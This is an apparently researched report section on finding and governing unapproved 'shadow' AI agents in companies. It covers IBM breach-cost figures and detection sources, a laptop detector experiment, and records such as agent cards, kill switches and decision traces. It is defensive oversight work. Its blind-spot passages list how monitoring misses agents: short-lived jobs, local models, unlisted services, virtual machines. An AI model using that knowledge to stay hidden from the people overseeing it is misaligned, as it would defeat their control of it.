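Four incidents are a small sample, and probably a biased one. An agent can be publicly blamed only if somebody knows it was involved, and a shadow agent's involvement is often unknown.

Suppose the online retailer's refund script misreads tickets from customers asking where their refund is, and pays 30 of them a second time. If each refund is £40, the retailer loses £1,200. The finance director may notice that refunds are up this month, but the payments provider's records look normal. She might suspect fraud or a careless support worker. If an approved agent had made the same mistake, somebody would have thought to check it. Anyone who writes up the problem will probably record it as a refund error, so no count of AI incidents will include it.

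When an agent inherits a person's permissions, the logs record its actions under that person's name, which makes incidents harder to trace to the agent. Surveys about agent incidents miss any that respondents haven't connected to an agent.

This reply is plausible, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that shadow agents are safe. But it doesn't show that there is much hidden harm, because it would explain the lack of cases equally well if there were none. It also seems less convincing for very large losses. After a $6.3 billion theft, investigators examine every machine and account involved, and they would have a good chance of finding an unapproved agent. Small overpayments, wrong database entries and quiet data leaks are much easier to miss.

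A company could get some evidence by taking 50 unexplained errors from the past year and checking whether a program using the same credentials was calling a language model at the time. If it found agents behind five of them, it would know that agents had been missing from its incident reports. Finding none would be only mildly reassuring, because records of model calls may be incomplete.

### What IBM's breach studies found

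IBM's yearly study of data breaches covers hundreds of companies and includes questions about unapproved AI. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the interviews. IBM, which sells security products, sponsors the study and analyses and publishes the results.

The most quoted result comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with high levels of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with low levels or none, a difference of $670,000. IBM counts unapproved chatbots as well as agents, so this difference isn't an estimate of what shadow agents cost.

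The share of breached organisations reporting a security incident that involved shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in the 2026 edition of IBM's Cost of a Data Breach Report, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a trade article. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the same figures. Of the 2026 incidents, 49% led to the loss or compromise of data and 42% disrupted operations. The organisation paid a regulatory fine in about one in five.

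The last two rows of the table below are calculated from IBM's averages. The calculations count each organisation as one breach and assume that the breaches without shadow AI account for the rest of the overall average.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations studied, all of them breached | 600 | 602 |
| Period of the breaches | March 2024 – February 2025 | March 2025 – February 2026 |
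| Interviews | 3,470 | 3,558 |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Organisations reporting a shadow AI incident | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of breaches involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Implied average cost of the other breaches | about $4.39 million | about $4.69 million |
| Implied difference | about $240,000 | about $700,000 |

On this measure, the difference roughly tripled in a year. The 2026 figure of $700,000 is close to the well-known $670,000, but the two aren't comparable. The $670,000 is the difference between organisations with more shadow AI and those with less, whether or not it played a part in the breach, while the $700,000 is the difference between breaches that involved shadow AI and those that didn't.

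The rise from 20% to 43% is also hard to interpret. Each edition uses a different set of organisations, matched on characteristics such as industry and size, so the figures don't follow the same companies over time. Staff probably used more unapproved AI in 2026, and companies probably also became better at recognising it after a breach, but either could account for most of the rise.

### Why the $670,000 doesn't show cause

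Companies with a lot of shadow AI probably differ from other companies in ways that also make breaches expensive. A shortage of security staff may be one of them. A short-staffed team has less time to review new tools, so employees adopt them without asking, and it also takes longer to deal with a breach. In the 2025 study, breaches cost an average of $5.22 million at organisations with a high level of security skills shortage and $3.65 million at the rest. That $1.57 million difference is more than twice the difference for shadow AI.

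Suppose that shadow AI adds nothing at all to the cost of a breach. Suppose also that 69% of the organisations with high shadow AI are short of security staff, compared with 27% of the others. These two percentages are invented, but the costs are IBM's:

- High shadow AI: 0.69 × $5.22 million + 0.31 × $3.65 million ≈ $4.73 million
- Low or no shadow AI: 0.27 × $5.22 million + 0.73 × $3.65 million ≈ $4.07 million

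Staffing alone would then produce a difference of about $660,000, almost exactly what IBM found. The real overlap between the two groups may well be smaller. If so, staffing would explain only part of the difference, but a company's size and the complexity of its systems could explain some of the rest. IBM acknowledges that it left out some variables and can't determine how much they might explain.

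The cause could also run in the other direction. IBM's cost figures include the cost of investigating the breach, and the more a company spends on investigators, the more likely it is to discover that its staff were using unapproved AI. Expensive breaches would then be associated with high levels of reported shadow AI even if the AI added nothing to the cost. IBM notes that organisations often don't look for shadow AI, and 11% of those in the 2025 study were unsure whether they had had an incident involving it.

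Another result from 2025 suggests that lack of approval may matter little to the cost of a breach. IBM tested 30 factors one at a time for their association with that cost. Shadow AI was associated with an extra $200,321, and the adoption of AI tools in general with an extra $193,511. The gap would probably be larger than $6,810 if unapproved AI were much more dangerous than approved AI. *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026), an article by the security vendor Kiteworks, reports a similar pattern in the 2026 edition of IBM's report, where AI-related incidents cost an average of $5.33 million and shadow AI incidents $5.39 million. The categories may overlap, though, so these comparisons are suggestive at best.

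Ponemon chose the organisations by judgment rather than at random, and IBM warns that margins of error can't be applied to the results. The researchers think their sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. They estimate costs from interviewees' answers rather than company accounts, and they exclude very small and very large breaches. The largest breach included in 2025 involved 113,620 records. Because every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, the data can't be used to tell whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely.

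### Visibility and access in the same data

In the 2025 study, organisations took an average of 185 days to identify a breach involving shadow AI, compared with 181 days for all breaches. Their own security teams and tools found 57% of the shadow AI breaches and 50% of breaches overall. Neither result fits well with the idea that unapproved AI does its damage mainly by being hard to see, since breaches involving it ought then to take much longer to find. However, a breach is counted as involving shadow AI only if somebody has noticed the shadow AI, so the best-hidden cases are missing here as well.

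IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations that reported an attack on their AI models or applications lacked proper controls on access to them, down from 97% a year earlier. This proves little by itself, because poor controls were common among all the breached organisations in the study. Only 40% of them applied access controls to their AI models and data, as ComplexDiscovery notes.

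The two figures together allow a rough comparison. About 21% of the organisations had an AI-related breach, and 8% of those had proper controls. For the overall figure to reach 40%, about 49% of the remaining organisations must have had controls:

(40 − 0.21 × 8) / 0.79 ≈ 49

About 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked controls, compared with about 51% of the others. This large difference fits what happened with Replit's agent and with Kiro. But the two questions may have used different standards, and people who have just had a breach are likely to judge their old controls harshly. Some of the other organisations may have had no AI to protect, which would make the real difference larger.

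In IBM's 2026 list of cost factors, breaches cost $201,165 more than average at companies with poor visibility into their applications and $225,622 less than average at companies with good identity and access management. These figures don't show whether visibility or access matters more, because the amounts are similar, IBM measured each factor in isolation, and a company that can't see its applications will also struggle to control who has access to them.

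## How can unknown agents be found?

An agent calls a language model and acts on the reply, and each step usually leaves a record. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public information to detect loss of control over AI, describes these records for agents that a company runs in the cloud. The model provider logs each call, and the company's own systems log what the agent's tools do. Outsiders can see almost none of these records. People inside the company can see much more, but they have to know where to look, and many of the records show only a program, an account or a sum of money.

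### Six places to look

Laptops are an obvious place to start. Microsoft says its security product, Defender, recognises more than 20 agents on Windows and macOS. It records who is using each agent, which services the agent reaches through MCP servers, and whether the agent acts without asking permission. But Defender works from a list of named products, such as Claude Code and Cursor, so it wouldn't recognise the online retailer's refund script. It also counts one agent for each combination of user, device and product, so a developer who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop appears as a single agent.

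Network logs can also reveal home-made scripts, since most have to contact a model provider. Security software compares the destinations in these logs with a catalogue of known services. One Microsoft product lists more than 31,000 applications but can't discover any outside its catalogue, as Canale and Soulis point out. The logs show which computer made a connection but not which program. If the retailer has approved Claude Code, the refund script's calls to the same provider will look like approved use. Models that run on the laptop produce no outside traffic, and office logs may miss connections made elsewhere, since laptops often leave the office network.

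OAuth grants reveal another group of agents, which run on a vendor's servers and access the company's data. Google gives administrators of its Workspace office software a list of every app that has accessed the company's Google data, with the number of users and the services each app requested. Details typically appear one or two days after an employee approves the app. By default, employees can connect any third-party app, so the list may be long. It also doesn't distinguish agents from ordinary software, because a calendar tool and an agent can request the same access.

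The list is especially useful after a breach elsewhere. In April 2026 the web-hosting company Vercel traced an intrusion to a small AI tool whose Google OAuth app had been compromised. The app's compromise may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. Vercel published the app's identifier, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). Google's list shows app identifiers, so an administrator at another company could check within minutes whether any colleagues had connected the tool.

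Service accounts are harder to check, because an agent may be using one created for another purpose, such as monthly sales reports. A change in activity is a better clue than the account's name. If the sales-report account starts reading customer records every ten minutes, an agent may be using it.

Companies that call models through their own cloud accounts have fuller logs. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that the standard log for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running models, records ordinary model calls with the caller's identity, IP address and the time. The log also records when somebody creates an agent with the service, but it records calls to that agent only if the company pays for extra logging. With the default settings, a security team could therefore see that a colleague had created an agent, but not how often anyone used it. A streamed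 reply adds a second log entry, so counting entries can overstate the number of model calls.

Agent-building platforms keep lists of the agents built on them. Defender detects all the custom agents that a company's staff have built in Copilot Studio, but only if the company has the right licences and has opted in to preview features, according to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*. The wider inventory also includes agents from Foundry and some non-Microsoft cloud platforms. Microsoft says another view lets administrators filter for agents with no owner. This could help them find agents that former employees left running.

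A final place to look is the bill for model use, which reaches people who never read a security log. Suppose the refund script handles 300 tickets a day with three model calls each, and each call uses 2,000 tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers measure use. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the script's 1.8 million tokens a day cost $5.40, or about $160 a month, which nobody in finance is likely to question. The timing of requests is a better clue than the amount billed, because few people send requests every ten minutes through Sunday night. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* shows how a company can rank callers by the tokens they use. The required log is off by default and can also store the full text of prompts and replies.

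The table assumes that the refund script runs on the developer's work computer and calls the model provider directly.

| Source | Agents it reveals | Agents it misses | What it shows of the refund script |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laptops** | Installed assistants, and some home-made scripts while they run | Agents in the cloud, very brief jobs, agents on personal devices | A general-purpose program, possibly with a link to a model provider |
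| **Network traffic** | Agents that contact a known AI service from the company's network | Agents using local models or unlisted services | A computer contacting a model provider every ten minutes |
| **OAuth grants and service accounts** | Vendors' agents and other apps connected to company data | Agents that use only API keys or a person's login | Permission to read the support mailbox |
| **Cloud logs** | Agents that use models in the company's own cloud accounts | Agents that call other providers directly | Nothing |
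| **Platform lists** | Low-code agents, including some without an owner | Scripts, and agents built on other platforms | Nothing |
| **Model bills** | Agents using models the company pays for by usage | Agents using personal keys, local models or flat-fee subscriptions | A small, regular charge, if the company pays for the key |

No source finds every agent, so the next step is to compare them. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), the most useful result is a list of disagreements between sources. Code for an agent that nobody put into use isn't much of a problem, but running software that holds a credential and appears in no known code is far more worrying. At the retailer, the regular night-time calls to a model provider would match nothing in the platform lists or the register of approved agents, which is a good reason to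 find out what is making them. The same comparison provides the data for a capture-recapture estimate.

Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which builds software for controlling agents. They haven't yet added their agent scanner to the running system, so their advice on comparing sources is a design argument with no results to support it. The system does already block any action that nobody has defined, and it logs the attempt so that an administrator can decide whether to allow the action in future. This reveals new behaviour by agents that request permission through the system, but a shadow AI agent will probably never do so.

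### Nine classes of agent and six layers of evidence

Home-made agents are the hardest kind to find on a laptop, and Canale and Soulis designed their open-source detector for Windows partly with these in mind. They begin by sorting the evidence on a computer into six layers:

1. **Identity:** the program's name, location and publisher's signature.
2. **Running process:** the command that started the program, and any other programs it has started.
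3. **Network:** the services it is connected to.
4. **Installation:** records of installed programs, packages and extensions.
5. **Settings:** configuration folders, lists of MCP servers and signs that a model key is present.
6. **History:** traces that Windows keeps of programs that ran earlier.

The second and third layers show what is happening now. The other four show what somebody has installed or used in the past, so they can reveal an idle agent.

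Canale and Soulis describe nine classes of agent software and where each usually leaves evidence. The classes overlap, since a coding agent may run inside an editor and start its own MCP servers.

| Class | Examples | Main evidence | Occasional evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | Identity, running process, network, settings, history | Installation |
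| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | Identity, network, installation, settings, history | Running process |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | Identity, network, installation, settings, history | Running process |
| Agents inside ordinary editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, settings | Identity, running process, history |
| Programs for running models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | All six layers | – |
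| Agentic browsers and extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history | Running process, settings |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, AutoGen | Network, installation | Running process, settings |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Running process, network | Settings |
| Supporting software | MCP servers, automated browsers | Running process, settings | Identity, network, installation |

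A commercial product leaves much more evidence than a script. On Canale and Soulis's test computer, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers, including an editor extension, its settings folders and a record of recent projects. A short Python script that behaved similarly left evidence in only two, a network connection and a command line it had opened. Windows identified the script only as Python, which developers use for many other purposes. An inventory of installed software would have found Claude Code but missed the script.

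### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

Security software has long caught unknown malware by watching what programs do. The same method could flag agents, which typically keep a connection to a remote service open and run commands on the computer, but it could also flag many of the tools that developers use every day. A package installer, for example, downloads software over an encrypted connection and then runs commands to set it up.

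Canale and Soulis turn this into a general argument. They call two programs **behavioural twins** if they do the same things on the computer but differ in identity, for example because one connects to a language model and the other to a service that is not AI. A detector that uses only behaviour, such as the programs a program starts and the timing of its connections, must classify both twins the same way. If only one twin is an agent, the detector will either flag both and raise a false alarm, or flag neither and miss the agent.

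In one pair from their experiment, for example, both programs are the same Python script with the same settings, apart from the address each contacts.

| | Agent | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| **Every five seconds, the script contacts** | Anthropic's model API | The public index of Python packages |
| **It then** | Sends a harmless command to an open command line | Sends the same command to an open command line |
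| **Behavioural rule:** does a script-running program have an encrypted web connection and an open command line? | Yes, so the rule flags it | Yes, so the rule flags it |
| **Detector's extra check:** does the connection lead to a known model service? | Yes, the address is in a range that Anthropic publishes for its API | No |
| **Detector's result** | Probable agent | Nothing to report |

The detector still needs evidence about the program's behaviour, because a connection to Anthropic could equally come from a simple chat program. The open command line suggests that the script can act on a reply. Canale and Soulis therefore first identify the service and then check what the program does on the computer.

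The logic is correct, but it applies strictly only to exact twins. Real agents and real developer tools differ in small ways that a better behavioural rule might pick up. A model's reply arrives in a distinctive stream, and an agent tends to run its next command just after the reply ends. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this and say that they tested only two simple rules. The argument matters more in practice if many ordinary programs are close to being twins, and a developer's laptop probably has quite a few. When they tried the broader of their two rules on a real workstation, it flagged a popular code editor and the Windows desktop.

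### What the experiment found

Canale and Soulis ran 24 test programs on one Windows 11 laptop. Twelve were synthetic agents, written in three programming languages and using several model providers. Three were AI components that aren't agents by themselves, such as an MCP server running alone. The other nine were benign: three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer tasks, and a program that had inherited a setting pointing to a model service but never used it.

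The test agents didn't contain a working model. Those that contacted an outside provider used an invalid key, so the provider rejected every request, and the script ran a harmless command on a schedule. This kept the tests cheap and repeatable, and a detector that never reads content can't tell that the model is missing. But unlike real agents, the test agents never paused to wait for a person or changed their behaviour halfway through a task.

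In each test, Canale and Soulis let the program settle for eight seconds and then monitored it for 24 seconds. The detector scanned three times in that period, while the simpler methods checked about once a second. The researchers ran all the tests five times with an ordinary user's access rights and counted a program as detected if the method flagged it in most runs.

| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Benign programs flagged, of 9 | AI components flagged, of 3 | Precision |
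|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the names of known products | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Behavioural rule for script-running programs | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Behavioural rule for any program | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Canale and Soulis's detector | 12 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 |

Leaving the AI components aside, nine of the first behavioural rule's 13 alarms were for agents, a precision of 0.69. Both rules flagged all three twins and a package installation. They missed an agent that used a model on the laptop itself and one that controlled a browser instead of a command line.

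The precision figures depend heavily on the mix of tests. Without the three twins, the behavioural rules would have scored 0.90 and 0.91, and with more twins they would have scored lower than they did. The detector's perfect score is based on only nine benign tests. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of all benign programs would still have about an 8% chance of passing all nine (0.75⁹ ≈ 0.08). The experiment is better evidence of which kinds of program each method gets wrong than of how often it would make mistakes in a company.

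Canale and Soulis say that their results make the detector look better than it is. Two of the 12 agents turned up in only three of the five runs. They had also corrected the detector after seeing some of the tests. An early version wrongly flagged the program with the inherited setting, and a later one missed all four agents whose providers share internet addresses with other companies' services. The corrected detector passed those five tests, which shows that the corrections work but not how well it would do on new programs.

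The third and probably most important reason is timing. Every scan took place within seconds of the agent starting, when the evidence was fresh. When a provider shares its addresses with other services, the detector has to identify it from the laptop's short-term record of recently looked-up names. In a separate test of agents that stayed connected for six minutes, the detector could no longer identify any provider after 295 seconds. It normally scans once an hour, so it would usually miss such agents.

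Agents that connect only now and then are also easy to miss. Canale and Soulis built one that called a model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call, then scanned for it 40 times at random moments. The connection was open during 18 of the scans, and the detector reported the agent in 15 of those, or 38% of all 40 scans. With so few scans, the true rate could plausibly be from 23% to 54%.

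A detection rate of 38% per scan would be good enough for an agent that works all day. Over eight hourly scans, the chance of detecting it at least once would be about 98% (1 − 0.625⁸), if the scans were independent. If an agent works for only ten minutes a day, an hourly scan has a one-in-six chance of running during that time, so the chance of detection is about 6% a day and 72% over 20 working days. This assumes that the timing varies. If the scans and the job run at fixed times, the scans may miss the job every day. Timing also affected the main experiment, where scans found the intermittent agent in three of the five ordinary runs but in none of five further runs with administrator rights. The difference was due to how the scans happened to line up with the agent's calls, not to the extra rights. A company could reduce this problem by varying its scan times.

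### Blind spots

Scans of company laptops miss several kinds of agent. Jobs that finish between two scans may leave no useful trace, and agents that run entirely in the cloud aren't on the laptop at all. Software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that developers use for ordinary testing, doesn't appear in the main system's records. The detector also misses agents that reach a model through a service not in its catalogue, and it doesn't cover Macs or personal devices. Canale and Soulis don't expect it to catch someone determined to hide an agent.

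The detector's strongest rule for home-made software flags programs that both connect to a model and start a command line or another program that can run commands. The refund script doesn't need to start either one, because it issues refunds through the payments provider's API. The detector would still report the script's connection to a model with reasonable confidence if the model provider had its own addresses. Otherwise it would record only a low-confidence finding, which doesn't trigger an alert. Business agents that move money or edit records could therefore be harder to find than coding agents, although their mistakes might cost more.

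A company can fill some of these gaps with other sources. Software that records events continuously would catch brief jobs, but it would produce much more data to store and search. Cloud logs and platform lists cover many agents that never run on a laptop. Contractors' own computers remain a gap because the client normally can't scan them.

The catalogue also needs constant upkeep. Canale and Soulis's version lists 39 tools and 184 entries for model services and related destinations, and it was already missing some new agents when they published it. One earlier version reported traces of a Copilot tool that wasn't installed, because another Copilot product had started using the same folder. Even correct findings can be misread, because two desktop AI products ran background services whether or not anybody was using them. "Active" in a report therefore doesn't mean that an employee was working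 with an agent.

### What scanning costs staff

A program that checks employees' laptops every hour for unapproved software is workplace monitoring, even if its purpose is to find agents. Canale and Soulis limited what their program collects. It records that a model key exists but not the key itself, and it records only when an agent's history folder last changed. It doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of files.

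The remaining data can still form a timeline of when someone uses an agent. If a person uses one throughout the day, hourly scans will produce about eight records per working day, or roughly 1,800 a year. A manager could use this timeline to judge how hard that person works, which has nothing to do with security. Canale and Soulis therefore treat decisions about how long to keep the records, and who may search them, as part of the design. Leaving out employees' names doesn't solve the problem, because a laptop usually belongs to one person.

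Some other sources are much more intrusive. The Bedrock log that ranks callers by tokens can also store everything they typed. Analysing encrypted network traffic can come close to reading it. Canale and Soulis cite a study that reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' replies from the sizes of the encrypted packets. A list of OAuth apps and the number of users for each reveals far less about any one person. A company could sensibly start with lists like that and scan laptops only for the agents those lists can't show.

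When the detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice but doesn't block the agent. The notice lists the tools the detector found, marks each as approved or not, and links to the company's AI policy. The window has no close button, and the user has to tick a box before the "I accept" button works. Accepting the notice doesn't give the user permission to keep the agent, and the notice returns at every scan until the agent is gone.

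Canale and Soulis give three arguments for informing people instead of blocking their tools. Blocking agents that the company can't see properly may push people towards personal devices, where it can see even less. Most people who run unapproved agents mean no harm and may not know that there is a policy. And companies already have other software that can block programs once somebody decides to. Microsoft (2026), by contrast, announced in May that administrators could see which devices were running OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, and block the common ways of running it. Microsoft said that, at an early stage, detection and blocking worked only on Windows devices managed through its Intune service. According to Microsoft's deployment guidance, quoted by Canale and Soulis, "end users are not notified or affected" by the scans.

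People may soon click through the hourly notice without reading it, and Canale and Soulis haven't tested it on employees. The saved acceptance shows only that software running under the user's account recorded a click. The notice goes to the person at the keyboard, so it doesn't help with an agent that runs under a service account or one that a former employee left behind. The developer of the refund script would learn that it was unapproved, but the finance director would hear about it only if someone read the detector's reports and told her.

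Data-protection and labour law also limit what an employer may do. Canale and Soulis discuss the rules in the EU and France, which they consider among the strictest. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a private company would typically rely on its legitimate interest in keeping its systems secure. Public authorities need a different legal basis for their official tasks. An employer can't normally rely on consent, even if employees click "I accept" on the notice, because they are rarely free to refuse. The employer must collect no more data than it needs and tell employees what it collects. It must also assess the risks to employees beforehand if those risks are likely to be high, and Canale and Soulis advise assuming that this applies to an hourly scan of every laptop.

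French labour law also requires employers to tell employees about a tool before using it to collect personal information about them. Companies with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the works council before introducing any technology for monitoring staff. Restrictions on employees' rights must be proportionate to their purpose. According to Canale and Soulis, France's data-protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work.

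Canale and Soulis recommend running the detector for a few weeks without its on-screen notice, so that the company can correct false alarms before interrupting anyone. In France, the company could leave the notice off during this trial, but it would still have to tell its staff about the detector, and consult the works council where the law requires it, before the first scan.

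## What should be recorded about each agent?

A search for unknown agents usually turns up partial evidence, such as a Python program that contacts a model provider every ten minutes. Before anyone can decide whether to keep the program, someone has to find out what it is for, what it can change and who will be responsible for it, and record the answers where others can read them.

In an April 2026 study, Elsayed and Jones asked people who govern AI in companies what they would want on record. They interviewed ten practitioners and experts at firms that were expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives involved in decisions about AI governance. 80.2% of the executives rated automatic blocking of agents that break a policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1%, about 15 fewer people, said the same of audit trails. 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as "highly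 critical", but this figure leaves out "critical" answers, so it can't be compared with the other two.

Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and they thank the firm's experts for informing the findings. They don't explain how they recruited the executives. The survey items were easy to agree with because respondents didn't have to choose between safeguards or say what they would pay for them. The percentages show what executives say they want, not whether companies with these safeguards have fewer incidents. The interviews are more useful because the practitioners described specific problems and what might help.

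### Five measures

Each measure that came out of the interviews answers a different question.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| **Agent inventory** | Which agents exist, who owns them, where do they run, and are they active? |
| **Agent card** | What may this agent do, and with what access? |
| **Dependency graph** | What else goes wrong if this agent fails or a thief takes it over? |
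| **Decision trace** | How did the agent arrive at this action? |
| **Kill switch** | How can a person stop it now? |

Nearly all the practitioners wanted an inventory before anything else. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one told Elsayed and Jones, who use "inventory" and "registry" interchangeably. It helps to distinguish them, because a company can have an expensive registry and still lack an inventory. An inventory lists every agent known to exist, approved or not, while a registry is a system for declaring agents so that people can approve, find and manage them.

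A dependency graph maps what each agent connects to, and what those things connect to in turn. Suppose the online retailer's refund agent uses a delivery vendor's agent to check whether a parcel arrived, and the vendor's agent checks the courier's system. If a fault at the courier marks every parcel as lost, the refund agent will refund customers for parcels they have received. Someone who looked only at the refund agent's direct connections wouldn't expect a courier to trigger refunds. The retailer can map those direct connections itself, but needs the vendor's help with the rest.

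The practitioners often valued decision traces above ordinary logs. A log entry might read "refund, £40, successful". The trace would also include the customer's complaint, the lookup that returned two £40 charges a minute apart, and the model's reply naming the refund function. If the customer had actually placed two separate orders, an engineer could use the trace to check whether the lookup returned bad data or the model misread good data. The practitioners also wanted context, such as how the agent had signed in and which permissions were active. Traces may include the model's written reasoning, which is worth reading, but the tool calls are stronger evidence because the reasoning is also model output and may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

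In a dispute, the other side may ask whether anyone has edited the record. Oswal and Cadeddu sign each entry and link it mathematically to the one before, so that a customer can check an exported copy without the vendor's systems. They admit that someone who controlled both the database and the signing key could still rewrite the history. Only people holding an earlier export could tell.

A kill switch should take effect before the agent's next action. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the software that authorises each action also checks the switch, so a stopped agent doesn't keep working until its credentials expire. The check has to be fast because it delays every action. No switch can recall an email or a refund that has already gone out, which is why practitioners worried most about failing agents with permission to change things.

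### A card for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer has found the developer's weekend script, reviewed it and moved it to the company's cloud account. Most rows of the script's card follow Elsayed and Jones's list of fields. The retailer would probably also want the added rows on the model, records, stopping and review.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Name and status** | Refund agent, version 7, live since 12 October 2026 |
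| **Purpose** | Refund duplicate charges and parcels that never arrived |
| **Owner** | Head of support; deputy, support operations manager |
| **Developer** | The e-commerce developer who wrote the original script |
| **Where it runs** | Company's cloud account, every ten minutes |
| **Model** | Commercial model, fixed version, through the company's account |
| **Inputs** | New support tickets; payment and delivery records for the order concerned |
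| **Outputs** | Refunds, emails to customers, notes on tickets |
| **Tools** | Look up payments, check delivery, issue refund, email customer, close ticket |
| **Connected agents** | Vendor's delivery agent, which relies on the courier's system |
| **Identity** | Its own service account, which no person or other program uses |
| **Permissions** | Read payments from the past 90 days; refund up to £50 per order and £2,000 a day |
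| **Evidence of least privilege** | On 9 November, the payments provider refused a test refund of £51 and the payroll system refused a test login |
| **Autonomy** | Semi-autonomous: refunds up to £50 unaided, passes larger claims to a support worker |
| **Expected behaviour** | 20 to 40 refunds a day; the owner gets an alert at 60 |
| **Risk assessment** | Medium: could refund the wrong order or send one customer's details to another |
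| **Records** | Decision traces, kept for 13 months |
| **How to stop it** | Head of support or on-call engineer disables the service account; refunds already sent stay sent |
| **Next review** | 9 February 2027, or before any change to the prompt, model, tools or limits |

"Least privilege" means that the agent has only the access its task requires. The card gives results from testing that access because a list of intended permissions can be wrong. The payments provider enforces the £50 limit, which is safer than putting it in the prompt, where a misleading ticket might get the model past it. Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside the agent's own program the weakest kind, since the team that builds the agent can change them in the same release.

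The finance director won't read 19 rows for each of 60 agents, so the middle column below lists only the answers she needs. The right column lists what an engineer woken at 3am needs.

| | Finance director | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| **What can it do?** | Pay customers up to £50 each and £2,000 a day without asking | Names of the functions, and the limits set at the payments provider |
| **Who answers for it?** | Head of support | On-call rota, and the location of the code |
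| **What could go wrong?** | Wrong refunds of up to £6,000 over a three-day weekend | Behaviour after a timeout, and how to check whether a refund went through before retrying |
| **Who can stop it?** | Head of support, at any hour | The account to disable, and the scheduled job to remove |
| **What changed last?** | Limit went up from £30 in November | Prompt and model versions, test results, steps for going back to version 6 |

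Someone has to keep these records current. Elsayed and Jones suggest generating cards automatically from the platforms agents run on and adding new test results as they arrive. That should work well for tools and permissions, but it won't supply an agent's purpose or owner, because a platform holds at most the builder's name.

The term "agent card" has another meaning that can confuse buyers. In the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard from Google, an Agent Card is a file that describes an agent to other agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists its contents as the agent's capabilities, the formats it supports and how to sign in to it. An agent can have a valid card of this kind without having a human owner.

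### An identity of its own

According to the card's identity row, nobody else uses the agent's account, but many companies can't say this about their agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, and the rest used credentials inherited from people.

If the refund agent signed in with the head of support's account, it could refund any amount, as she can. The quickest way to stop it would be to lock her out of that account.

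People can mean several things by an agent's identity, and Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four:

- **The model:** the trained system, which may serve thousands of other companies at the same moment.
- **The configured agent:** this prompt with these tools, which the retailer calls the refund agent.
- **The running program:** the copy that started at 10:20 on a particular server.
- **The delegated authority:** permission to issue refunds, which comes from the head of support.

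An access system can identify the running program quite reliably from where it runs and which account it uses, but this doesn't guarantee what the model will do next. Delegated authority is harder to check when one agent passes work to another. Each handover should narrow the permissions, so that the delivery agent can't issue refunds just because the refund agent sent it a query. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for verifying a chain of several handovers.

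An agent with its own identity can also have access that expires quickly. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe just-in-time access, which a system grants for one task and withdraws when the task ends. An agent that never holds a credential between tasks has "zero standing privilege". At the start of each run, the refund agent could receive a credential that expires five minutes later, so a thief who copied it would have little time to use it.

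### When the owner leaves or the project ends

If the refund agent uses the head of support's login and she resigns, the IT department has to either stop the agent or leave her account open. The same problem arises when an agent uses a contractor's login and the contractor leaves.

If the agent has its own account, only its owner has to change. The personnel department's leaving checklist could include the question "which agents does this person own?", and the head of support's manager could have a week to name a successor. The agent should pause if nobody accepts ownership. An engineer should also replace any keys that the departing owner could have copied.

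The end of a project is easier to miss than an employee's departure, because there is no offboarding step such as returning a laptop. If the retailer buys a payments system that handles refunds itself, somebody needs to disable the refund agent's account, cancel its keys and OAuth grants with the services that issued them, and remove its scheduled job. It is sensible to leave the account disabled for two weeks before deleting anything, because another team may rely on the agent. The company should keep the agent's card and traces after deleting it, since a customer can dispute a refund months later.

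Software can do some of this. EPC Group, a consultancy, describes Microsoft rules that expire agents after 90, 180 or 365 days of inactivity and retire those without owners. Inactivity alone is a poor guide to whether an agent is still needed. An agent that prepares the annual accounts may be idle for eleven months, while a forgotten script that runs every ten minutes never looks inactive.

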